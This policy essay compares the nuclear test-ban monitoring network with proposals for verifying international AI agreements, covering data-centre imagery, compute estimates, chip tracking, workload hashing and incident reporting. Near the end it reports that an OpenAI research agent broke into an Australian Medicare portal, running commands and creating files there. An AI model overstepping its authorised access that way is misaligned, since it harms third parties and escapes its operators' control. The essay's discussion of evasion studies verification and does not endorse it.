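Hydrophones pick up whale song, and biologists have used IMS recordings from Diego Garcia to identify what may be a previously unknown population of pygmy blue whales. Climate researchers use hydrophone data to track ocean warming, because sound travels faster in warmer water. If the sound of similar earthquakes reaches the same hydrophone a little earlier each year, the water along its path has probably warmed. In *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States*, Floyd says that some data also help to predict the start of monsoon rains.

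Aviation has been slower to benefit. Infrasound can reveal an eruption at a remote volcano whose ash might endanger aircraft. Experts were discussing this use before the 2004 tsunami, but the CTBTO still called it an "emerging" possibility in its comments for the UN's 2015 disaster conference.

### Do civil benefits keep the treaty's support alive?

The CTBTO has long hoped that civil uses would help justify the cost of the network. CTBTO (2007) reported that experts meeting in Budapest had discussed the need to "validate the Member States' investment" in the IMS. In theory, a government that finds the data useful every day should be more willing to pay for the system.

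Governments have welcomed the data. When Japan signed its agreement, its ambassador said the country would have "more accurate and more rapid information" (AFP, *Japan signs deal on tsunami warning data*, 2008). The Philippine foreign secretary called the data "very, very important". These statements show that both countries valued the service, but not that it changed their policy on nuclear testing. Diplomats tend to say such things at signing ceremonies, and both countries had ratified the treaty years earlier.

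The budget offers little support for the theory. After 20 years of tsunami cooperation, the member states still froze the CTBTO's budget for 2026 and 2027, and many paid late. They might have given less without the civil benefits, but there is no way to test that.

A country can value the data and still lack the money or staff to keep its own stations running. Indonesia suffered the most deaths in the 2004 tsunami and has had a tsunami agreement since at least 2014, so it has an unusually good reason to maintain its stations. Yet two of its six auxiliary stations returned to service only in 2025, with the CTBTO's help, and the others still need work.

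The strongest argument for a benefit is that an agency that uses the data every day for tsunami warnings has a reason to ask its government to keep the equipment running. Necmioglu and colleagues say that in most cases the same agency is both the NDC and the tsunami warning centre. The argument is plausible, though they give no example of a station or an NDC that kept operating because of this.

Treaty membership has grown since the trial began, from 175 signatories and 120 ratifications in March 2005 to 188 and 179 now. But a state doesn't have to ratify the treaty to get tsunami data, so the service gives signatories no practical reason to ratify.

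CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) gives the harm that nuclear testing did in the Pacific as Tonga's reason for joining. Tonga seems the most likely country to have joined for civil reasons, because it was not a signatory when its volcano erupted in 2022, so it had no right to IMS data, and it signed and ratified four and a half years later. But the announcement mentions neither the eruption nor tsunami warnings. CTBTO publicises its civil work, so it would probably have mentioned them if either had influenced the decision.

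Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, three have done so since March 2005: Vietnam, Colombia and Indonesia. Indonesia had the most to gain from tsunami data, but it announced its decision to ratify at a 2010 conference on nuclear non-proliferation and presented it as a step towards disarmament.

Access to tsunami data has not led the nine holdouts to ratify the treaty. The United States and Russia both receive the data, yet the United States has not ratified and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Floyd himself says the signatories have not ratified for "their own particular geostrategic reasons". Withholding data has not worked either. India, which received no IMS data in December 2004, opened its own tsunami warning centre in 2007 and still has not signed the treaty.

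## What an AI monitoring network could measure

When North Korea tested a bomb, the shock waves crossed its borders within minutes, and the government could not stop them. Training an AI model sends out no such signal. Thousands of chips in a data centre run for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers (called weights) that determine how the model behaves. From outside, almost the only physical signs are heat and electricity use, and neither shows what the chips are calculating.

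A nuclear test also happens at one moment in one place, whereas a training run can pause, resume or use several sites. A training run breaks no international rule unless states have agreed on a limit. Seismologists can find an undeclared explosion, but most AI data would become useful only when compared with a declaration, for example to show that a site is larger than its owner reported. Hosts would therefore have to declare their sites and chips before a monitoring network had much to check.

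### Seven sources of data

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. A government can use five by itself, including satellite images and customs records. Three need the suspected country to let inspectors in, and two depend on international rules about how companies design chips. The table applies a similar test to seven possible sources of data.

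| Source | What it shows | Host's consent | What would count as an event | Secrets it could expose | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Where large sites are and roughly how much power they can use | Not needed for satellites, needed for drones | An undeclared site, or one larger than declared | Few, since anyone can buy the images | In use |
| Power use | An upper limit on how much a site can calculate | Needed for meter readings | Much more power than the declared chips need | When and how hard a site works | Estimates in use, shared readings only proposed |
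| Chip sales and registries | How many chips exist and who owns them | Needed for a registry, not for sales estimates | Chips that nobody can account for | Customers and expansion plans | Sales estimates in use, an international registry only proposed |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needed | A chip that has moved or stopped answering | The locations of private or military sites | Inspections possible now, secure remote checks still in development |
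| Signed workload records | What the chips calculated | Needed | A record that a repeat calculation contradicts | Weights, training methods and users' data | Designs and research |
| Test results | What a finished model can do | Needed | A model that reaches an agreed danger level | Capabilities and weaknesses | Tests in use, proof that testers had the right model still in development |
| Incident reports | Failures and misuse that have already happened | Needed, unless someone leaks them | An accident, theft or misuse above an agreed level | Security flaws | Possible without new technology, but states would need a common definition |

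The sources that need no consent reveal the least about what the chips are doing. A satellite, for example, records only the building where training might take place.

### What satellites can see

The best public example of this kind of monitoring comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

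The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

computing power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks that about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

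The method also works in countries where companies publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia, where analysts concluded that buildings were operating because blurred colours showed that the fans were turning. They estimated the site at 170 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the estimate had been 184 MW until November 2026.

Images can also be used to check companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, with company announcements and found that they didn't always match. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images of another Memphis site showed only 350 MW of cooling. Five months later, the site had grown so much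 that Epoch AI put its computing power at 946 MW. A monitoring network would therefore need new images often.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whom the Federation of American Scientists cites, argued in 2024 that it is hard to work out the number and type of chips in a building from a picture of its roof. The estimate for Colossus 2 supports them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses images mainly to confirm when each stage was ready. It takes the number of processors in the first stages from a document the owner filed before selling shares, and no such document would be published for a military data centre.

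Epoch AI's database covered about 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, though the share could be from 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and acknowledges that the many smaller ones could add up to a significant amount of capacity.

### From megawatts to calculations

Power sets an upper limit on how much a site can calculate, and Colossus 2 is a good example. The AI company SpaceXAI owns it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts its computing power at about 946 MW, second only to a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW. The calculation has the same purpose as converting a magnitude into a yield:

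total compute = (site power ÷ power per chip) × speed of one chip × share of that speed used × time

Suppose the site had only chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. Each chip needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and network, and can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. In training, it might achieve 40 per cent of that rate.

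- 946 MW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 676,000 chips
- 676,000 × 10¹⁵ = 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second at full speed
- 40 per cent of that = 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second
- 2.7 × 10²⁰ × 2.6 million seconds = about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days

The assumptions vary in quality. The figure of 1.4 kW per H100 may be slightly too high. The chip alone uses 700 watts, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), so the figure allows another 700 watts for everything around it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI's older site at 340 MW for the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, or about 1.2 kW each.

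The speed of 10¹⁵ is about right for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. The 40 per cent is an assumption, because outsiders can't measure how much time a company's chips spend waiting for data. If the real share were 30 per cent, the total would fall to about 5 × 10²⁶.

A bigger problem is that Colossus 2 doesn't use H100s. Epoch AI thinks the site has newer Nvidia chips with the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s. Using 8-bit numbers and running at the same 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could do about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days, more than three times as much as H100s drawing the same power.

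Estimating computing capacity from power use therefore depends on the type of chip, much as estimating nuclear yield depends on the type of rock. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kW for the capacity of one H100, while Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, needs about 2.1 kW. An analyst who assumed that Horinger's chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

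Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest runs have probably grown since, but several proposed treaties would set limits close to that figure or below it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four such proposals, with limits on total training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The next table shows how long Colossus 2 would take to reach these limits if one training run could use the whole site at 40 per cent of full speed.

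| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | With H100-class chips | With the chips Epoch AI thinks it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The lowest of the four proposed limits | 1 hour | 19 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Another proposed limit, and the largest models of 2024 | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | The two highest proposed limits | 43 days | 13 days |

The threefold uncertainty about the chips matters a great deal for a limit of 10²⁷ but hardly at all for the lower limits, because the site could exceed those within a day on either assumption.

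### Training a model or serving its users?

None of these figures shows that anyone at Colossus 2 trained a model. The chips can also run finished models for millions of users, and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor share the site. A site also doesn't always run at full power. Epoch AI says the average large AI data centre draws 60 to 80 per cent of its power capacity.

Meter readings would show how much of its capacity a site was using, and according to the draft treaty, governments would share them more readily than other intelligence. But the meters would have to measure the power source the site actually uses. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, Colossus 2 had no power from the local utility in mid-May 2026 and ran on gas turbines nearby. The grid operator's records would have shown none of this power use, but satellite images showed an estimated 59 turbines.

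Even a perfect meter might not reveal a training run. In the H100 example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use only 1.4 per cent of the site's monthly computing capacity. An ordinary change in the number of users could easily hide a difference that small.

Training and serving AI models produce different patterns of power use, which an analyst might learn to recognise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that this would work against a well-resourced government trying to deceive inspectors. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, so that they knew what the declared work should look like.

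They see more promise in limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. When many chips train one model together, they have to exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights. A chip that answers users' questions sends out mostly text, which is very little data. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allow only a slow connection to the rest of the site. The group could still serve users, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to enter the building to check that nobody had added a faster connection.

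### Counting chips and locating them

A monitoring network could also track the chips instead of looking for the buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach, partly because training one model across many smaller sites is becoming easier, and partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Three companies supply the special memory the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

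Public estimates already cover a large share of the chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI published a database of chip sales totalling more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often don't publish exact sales. By mid-2026, Koopmanschap and Barten were using a total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to a company and 1.1 million to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

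Knowing who bought a chip doesn't show where it is. A registry could record each new chip from the factory to the data centre, but for chips already sold, it would have to rely on their owners' declarations. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They could start immediately if the hosts let them in.

A remote check would be less intrusive. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, and the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Delays on the line make the result less precise, but they can't make a distant chip seem close. Several servers in different countries can narrow down the location, much as several seismic stations do for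 an earthquake.

The chip has to sign its answers, as IMS stations sign their data, or another computer could answer in its place. Someone who extracted the chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on such checks. A location check also can't show what the chip is computing.

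### Records of the work itself

Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre to find out what its chips had calculated. The operator could log every job, including how many chips it used and for how long. Inspectors would pick some jobs and repeat parts of them on computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched and the declared jobs accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little time would be left for a secret training run.

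In the Colossus 2 example, with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for more than 98.6 per cent of the month's capacity if the chips were H100-class, and more than 99.5 per cent with the newer chips. A higher limit would be much easier to verify.

The obvious objection is that the records could reveal a company's methods, weights and customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to reduce this risk. Devices on every line into and out of the data centre would hash all the data passing through. The operator would keep the original data, and the inspectors would receive only the hashes, from which they couldn't reconstruct it.

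Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash. The operator would send them to a secure facility, which would check that they matched the hash, repeat the calculation and report whether it followed the rules, without showing anyone the contents. The inspectors wouldn't have to check everything. If a share *p* of the records is false and they choose *k* at random, their chance of picking at least one false record is:

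1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much data the site handles, which is a great advantage at a site with hundreds of thousands of chips.

The design also means that neither side has to trust a processor built by the other. The operator can watch everything the device sends to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only hashes. The device rewrites technical details of the traffic, such as its exact timing, that the operator could otherwise use to send hidden messages.

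Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The hashes cover data that enter or leave the site, so they wouldn't directly stop a secret calculation inside it, but they would make it much harder to get the result out unnoticed. Someone would still have to check the building for hidden connections. AI calculations also don't always give exactly the same result twice, which makes it harder to tell a genuine record from a false one.

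### Test results and incident reports

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, so states might also want to know what a model can do. They could agree on tests, such as whether the model can help someone break into computer networks, and share the results. Unlike high electricity use, a dangerous test result would count as an event.

A developer could test a weaker model than the one it uses. To guard against this, Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The protected part could also confirm that the tested model has the same weights as the one the developer is training or using. They expect simple versions of this system soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable government. They also warn that the tests are immature, since a model may do poorly only because the testers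 didn't find the right way to ask.

Incident reports would cover events that tests had missed, such as a theft of model weights or a model causing damage outside its developer's control. They are probably the easiest source to start with because they need no new hardware, but they are also the easiest to withhold, since an accident inside a data centre might leave no evidence visible from outside. If only honest developers reported their accidents, those developers would look more dangerous than the others.

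Employees could correct some of this. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to work and could help verify many kinds of claims. An engineer may know about a secret training run that no satellite could detect. But a whistleblower's account is harder for other governments to check than a seismogram, and giving it might endanger the whistleblower.

### What verification researchers conclude

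Early work took nuclear arms control as its model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how states had checked compliance with non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans. It found no known major failure in the strongest system of each type, including the IMS. This record is encouraging, but it wouldn't include violations that nobody detected.

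The IAEA used to concentrate on nuclear sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. The IAEA's experience is a closer precedent for AI monitoring than the IMS is, because AI inspectors would also begin with declared sites and would have no worldwide signal to alert them to undeclared ones.

Baker concluded that states could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification had been, but only if they prepared. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited initial system that they could expand quickly once governments wanted more, as they had done with nuclear inspections.

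A year later, Scher and Thiergart thought countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they had to do so very soon. But most of the methods they examined still needed years of research, so an early agreement would have to rely on inspectors with extensive access to data centres. The governments that most need checking may be the least willing to grant that access.

Later work has filled in some of the technical details. Cankaya and colleagues built on two 2025 proposals, one by Baker and co-authors for taps on network cables and one by Ben Harack and colleagues for a "digital perimeter" around a data centre. Moving from design to working equipment has been slower. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one type of secure monitoring device for existing chips would take less than two years to design and test. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the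 methods for monitoring known chips as unfinished.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the task into three parts: monitoring known chips, keeping track of new ones and finding hidden ones. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that most attention had gone to the first part. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. As developers learn to train capable models with less compute, states would have to lower the compute limit, and inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. Large sites are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and a government might be able to conceal even a fairly large one.

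Their argument is convincing about the direction of the problem but less so about the exact size at which a site escapes detection. As they acknowledge, that figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. Monitoring the supply of new chips would also help, because a hidden site that couldn't get them would gradually fall behind.

The IMS also has difficulty with small events, but the physics of an explosion doesn't change. An AI network's task would get harder each time developers found a more efficient way to train models. Koopmanschap and Barten also considered only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China could each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

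## Who would host, share and judge AI monitoring data

After agreeing on what to measure, governments would still have to decide who runs the equipment, who sees the results and who can say that a state has broken the rules. The CTBTO's arrangements suit explosions, which states can detect from abroad. Several of these arrangements would also suit AI, but giving every member the raw data probably wouldn't.

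### National hosting, signed data and one technical centre

The best reason to use national hosting for AI monitoring is that governments already accept it for nuclear monitoring. Each state would run the monitoring equipment in its own data centres to a common standard. But a host could switch the equipment off or feed it false data, and stations in other countries could not detect a secret training run as they can a large explosion. AI monitoring would therefore need inspections from the start, whereas the CTBTO has operated for nearly 30 years without them.

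States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, inspectors watched some of the other side's facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to hold a restricted item (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). But such access can end quickly, as it did when Russia halted inspections under a later treaty in August 2022.

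Signing records is the easiest practice to copy, because the technology exists and any member could check that nobody had altered a record. A signature can't show that the record was true when it was signed, so inspectors would still have to count chips and repeat calculations. If a developer's AI system broke into another computer, inspectors could also compare the developer's record with that computer's logs.

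A single technical centre would give every government the same starting point, as the IDC does. If it held companies' raw records, it would also be an obvious target for spies. Operators could reduce that risk by keeping the originals and sending the centre only signed reports and hashes. The centre then couldn't search old records by itself, the way the IDC can search old seismograms. It would have to ask the operator for them, and the operator might have deleted them, although the hashes would show that something was missing.

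### Equal access and trade secrets

Any signatory can examine the CTBTO's recordings, so no government has to rely on the CTBTO or a rival to tell it what they show. Seismograms contain little commercially valuable information, but raw AI records might include a model's weights, the methods used to train it, users' private conversations or details that would help someone break into a computer network.

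Copying such records can do much more harm than copying a seismogram, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while a recording of a nuclear test doesn't provide a bomb. If nearly 190 governments could download the weights, poor security at any one of them could allow the weights to be stolen.

Security flaws are just as hard to share, because a centre that told all its members about an unrepaired flaw could lead to an attack. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI had cut the usual time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

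Commercial secrecy has blocked verification before. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. The convention has no formal inspections, and defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

Baker is more hopeful, because states have disclosed sensitive information when the stakes were high. Nearly all declared the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a site's location reveals much less than a record of what happens inside it.

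Governments could share less than the CTBTO does in three ways:

| Option | What members would see | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share only derived figures | The number of chips or the compute used, in broad bands | Reveals little about models or users | Members can't recalculate the figures |
| Share incident reports first | What went wrong, when, and whom it affected | The victim usually needs the information anyway | Covers only failures that someone reports |
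| Let inspectors see more than members | A short finding about the raw data | Someone outside the company has checked | Members have to trust the inspectors |

Even derived figures can reveal secrets. A company's monthly compute use might show when it began training a new model, so the centre would have to publish the figures as broad ranges, months later. The operator could attach a hash of the underlying records, so that inspectors could check the figure if someone challenged it.

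Incident reports can't show whether a state is keeping to a limit on training. To check that, inspectors would need either the raw records or a site trusted by both sides where they could repeat part of the work. Scher and Thiergart call building such a site "a tall order". They also consider replacing the human inspectors with an AI system that both sides trust. It could examine everything and report only its conclusion, but this depends on technical progress that may not come.

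It seems most realistic to give all members incident reports and broad figures, and to let inspectors examine raw records after a challenge. This would protect most secrets, but ordinary members would have to trust the inspectors' account of the most important evidence.

### Could states still judge for themselves?

The CTBTO can avoid accusing anyone because its members have the recordings. If an AI centre withheld the data and also refused to draw conclusions, most governments would have nothing to judge.

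Its inspectors would therefore have to report specific findings, for example that a job declared at 10²⁴ FLOP had actually used 3 × 10²⁵. If the limit were 10²⁵, that finding would in effect be a judgment that the limit had been broken. Governments could still decide whether the breach was deliberate and how to respond. The IAEA works roughly this way. It reports what it finds but leaves sanctions to the UN Security Council.

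This would put the centre's staff under more political pressure than the IDC's analysts face. The staff could protect themselves somewhat by publishing their methods and any disagreements. For incident reports, a strict rule against verdicts makes more sense, because the victim has its own evidence and the two sides may agree on what happened.

### Help for weaker states and benefits for all

Few governments have people who could interpret an AI company's logs. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, even the main American agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Training and free software, like those the CTBTO provides, would help poorer countries use the data they received.

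Some of this help could be misused, because anyone who learns to test whether a model can break into a network also learns how to make it break in. The centre could leave out those skills and instead teach officials to read a report, confirm a break-in and repair the damage.

Wasil and colleagues found that the IAEA and the OPCW support peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry to encourage states to take part. An AI body could offer access to models or chips, but that might spread the capabilities it was meant to control. Warnings about security flaws would be a safer benefit, and the agencies that defend government networks could use them every week. The warnings probably wouldn't persuade an unwilling AI power to join, since tsunami data haven't persuaded any of the test ban's nine holdouts to ratify, but they would give members a reason to keep someone on duty to read the reports.

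### A limit that has to move

A nuclear explosion of any size breaks the test-ban treaty, but a limit on training compute would go out of date as training became more efficient. If developers needed only a quarter as much compute to train an equally capable model, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to have the same effect.

Developers have tried to allow for this in their safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reports that OpenAI's rules called for new tests each time "effective compute" doubled, Anthropic's each time it rose fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold. Effective compute takes account of better methods as well as more calculation. Her advice was for a possible US government project, but it would also suit an international one. Developers would report at regular intervals, after each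 large increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. They would have to report well before a model became dangerous, to leave some margin in case the rules were slightly out of date.

Someone would still have to update the figures. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists. A technical committee could instead decide by majority, but a country that expected to be outvoted might refuse to join.

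Incident reports avoid part of this problem, because breaking into a government server is an incident however much compute was used to train the model. Governments would still have to agree on whether to count less obvious cases, such as an agent that tried to break in and failed.

### What companies have to tell governments

Host states own and operate the IMS stations, but private companies hold most of the records about advanced AI, so a government can share only what it can get from those companies. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October 2026 that no US federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some US states had passed reporting laws, but two bills had stalled in Congress. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies contained no reporting deadlines and no duty to inform regulators.

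According to Hastings-Woodhouse, President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the US government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it was no longer in force by early 2025. China has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin say it divides AI oversight among several agencies and has no specialised national body for AI safety.

A treaty could deal with this by requiring each member to pass a reporting law. Baker points out that nuclear verification also had to cover both companies and governments.

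In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said either side could use it to warn the other promptly about serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing models before release.

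The channel's value depends on details that neither government has made public. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked how the agreement defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line. President Xi Jinping called for more coordination on AI risks when he met President Trump on 19 November, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives no details of the channel. Three days earlier, Washington had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, a move China opposed.

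The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators might notice an incident that a company failed to report, but the promises are voluntary and the companies can withdraw them.

### A small incident data centre

Governments could try out the CTBTO's design on incidents before attempting to monitor training. In the following illustration, a developer sends each report to its home state, the affected state and an international centre at the same time. Different readers see different parts of it:

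| Part of the report | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Developer, countries involved, time of the incident and time of discovery | All members |
| Type and harm | For example, a break-in or stolen weights, and what damage followed | All members, without personal details |
| Certainty | Confirmed, probable or unknown | All members |
| Security weakness | How the AI system got in | Developer and affected state, then all members after repair |
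| Task | What the developer or user had told the AI system to do | Affected state and inspectors |
| Full logs | The system's actions and messages | Inspectors, on the developer's premises |

The deadlines would be:

- Within 7 days of any run in which an agent could reach the internet, the developer checks what it did there.
- Within 48 hours of discovering a possible incident, the developer sends a first report.
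- Within 1 hour of receiving it, the centre alerts a duty officer in the affected state.
- Within another 24 hours, all members receive the parts meant for them.
- Within 30 days, the developer sends a full report.

The one-hour deadline has a precedent in CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 for its most urgent intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in its first year CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

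The developer would sign every report, and the centre would add its own signature and the time of receipt. Corrections would appear beside the original, so nobody could change a report unnoticed. Developers would also send the centre a daily hash of their agents' instructions and logs, so that inspectors in a later dispute could tell whether anyone had changed those records.

The centre would publish what each side said and what its own staff confirmed. It would not say who was to blame or whether anyone had broken the law.

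### The design applied to the Medicare break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in GMT.

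The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

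The table shows the latest date for each step if OpenAI and the centre had met the deadlines:

| Step | What happened | With the 48-hour deadline | With the 7-day check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | 19 June | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers it | By 12 August | 12 August | 26 June |
| Australia receives a report | 10 September | 14 August | 28 June |
| The prime minister's office knows | 19 September | Soon after 14 August | Soon after 28 June |

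The 48-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 27 days, and the check would have brought it forward by another 47. About two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, so a law that only required companies to report known incidents would have left most of the delay in place.

Checking agents this often seems feasible. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet unexpectedly. He said this had let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026)).

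The rule against verdicts would have caused no difficulty in this case. Australia needed the facts sooner, but it did not need an international ruling, because OpenAI admitted what had happened and Services Australia confirmed the weakness. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law.

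A break-in between rivals would be harder. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The agent's instructions would be the best evidence, and the daily hash would show that nobody had changed them afterwards. But a government planning an attack could write harmless-looking instructions from the start, and the hash couldn't reveal that.

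The centre would also depend on developers to report incidents that no outsider had noticed. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Inspectors could have checked a sample of those records, but for now outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account.

On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI regulator, independent evaluation of models and rapid reporting of incidents (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). He accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. But the review only recommends that officials consider reporting rules, and it sets no duty or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Until a law passes, companies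 can decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a legal duty, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Governments may therefore be as reluctant as companies to share details of an incident.

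### Proposals for larger bodies, and the doubts

Researchers have proposed much more ambitious institutions. Wasil and colleagues list bodies that would set standards, monitor compliance, look for unauthorised AI development or certify national regulators, as well as a joint international project to develop advanced AI safely. Baker's history of nuclear verification supports a smaller start, because inspectors checked research reactors before all of a state's nuclear facilities, and medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

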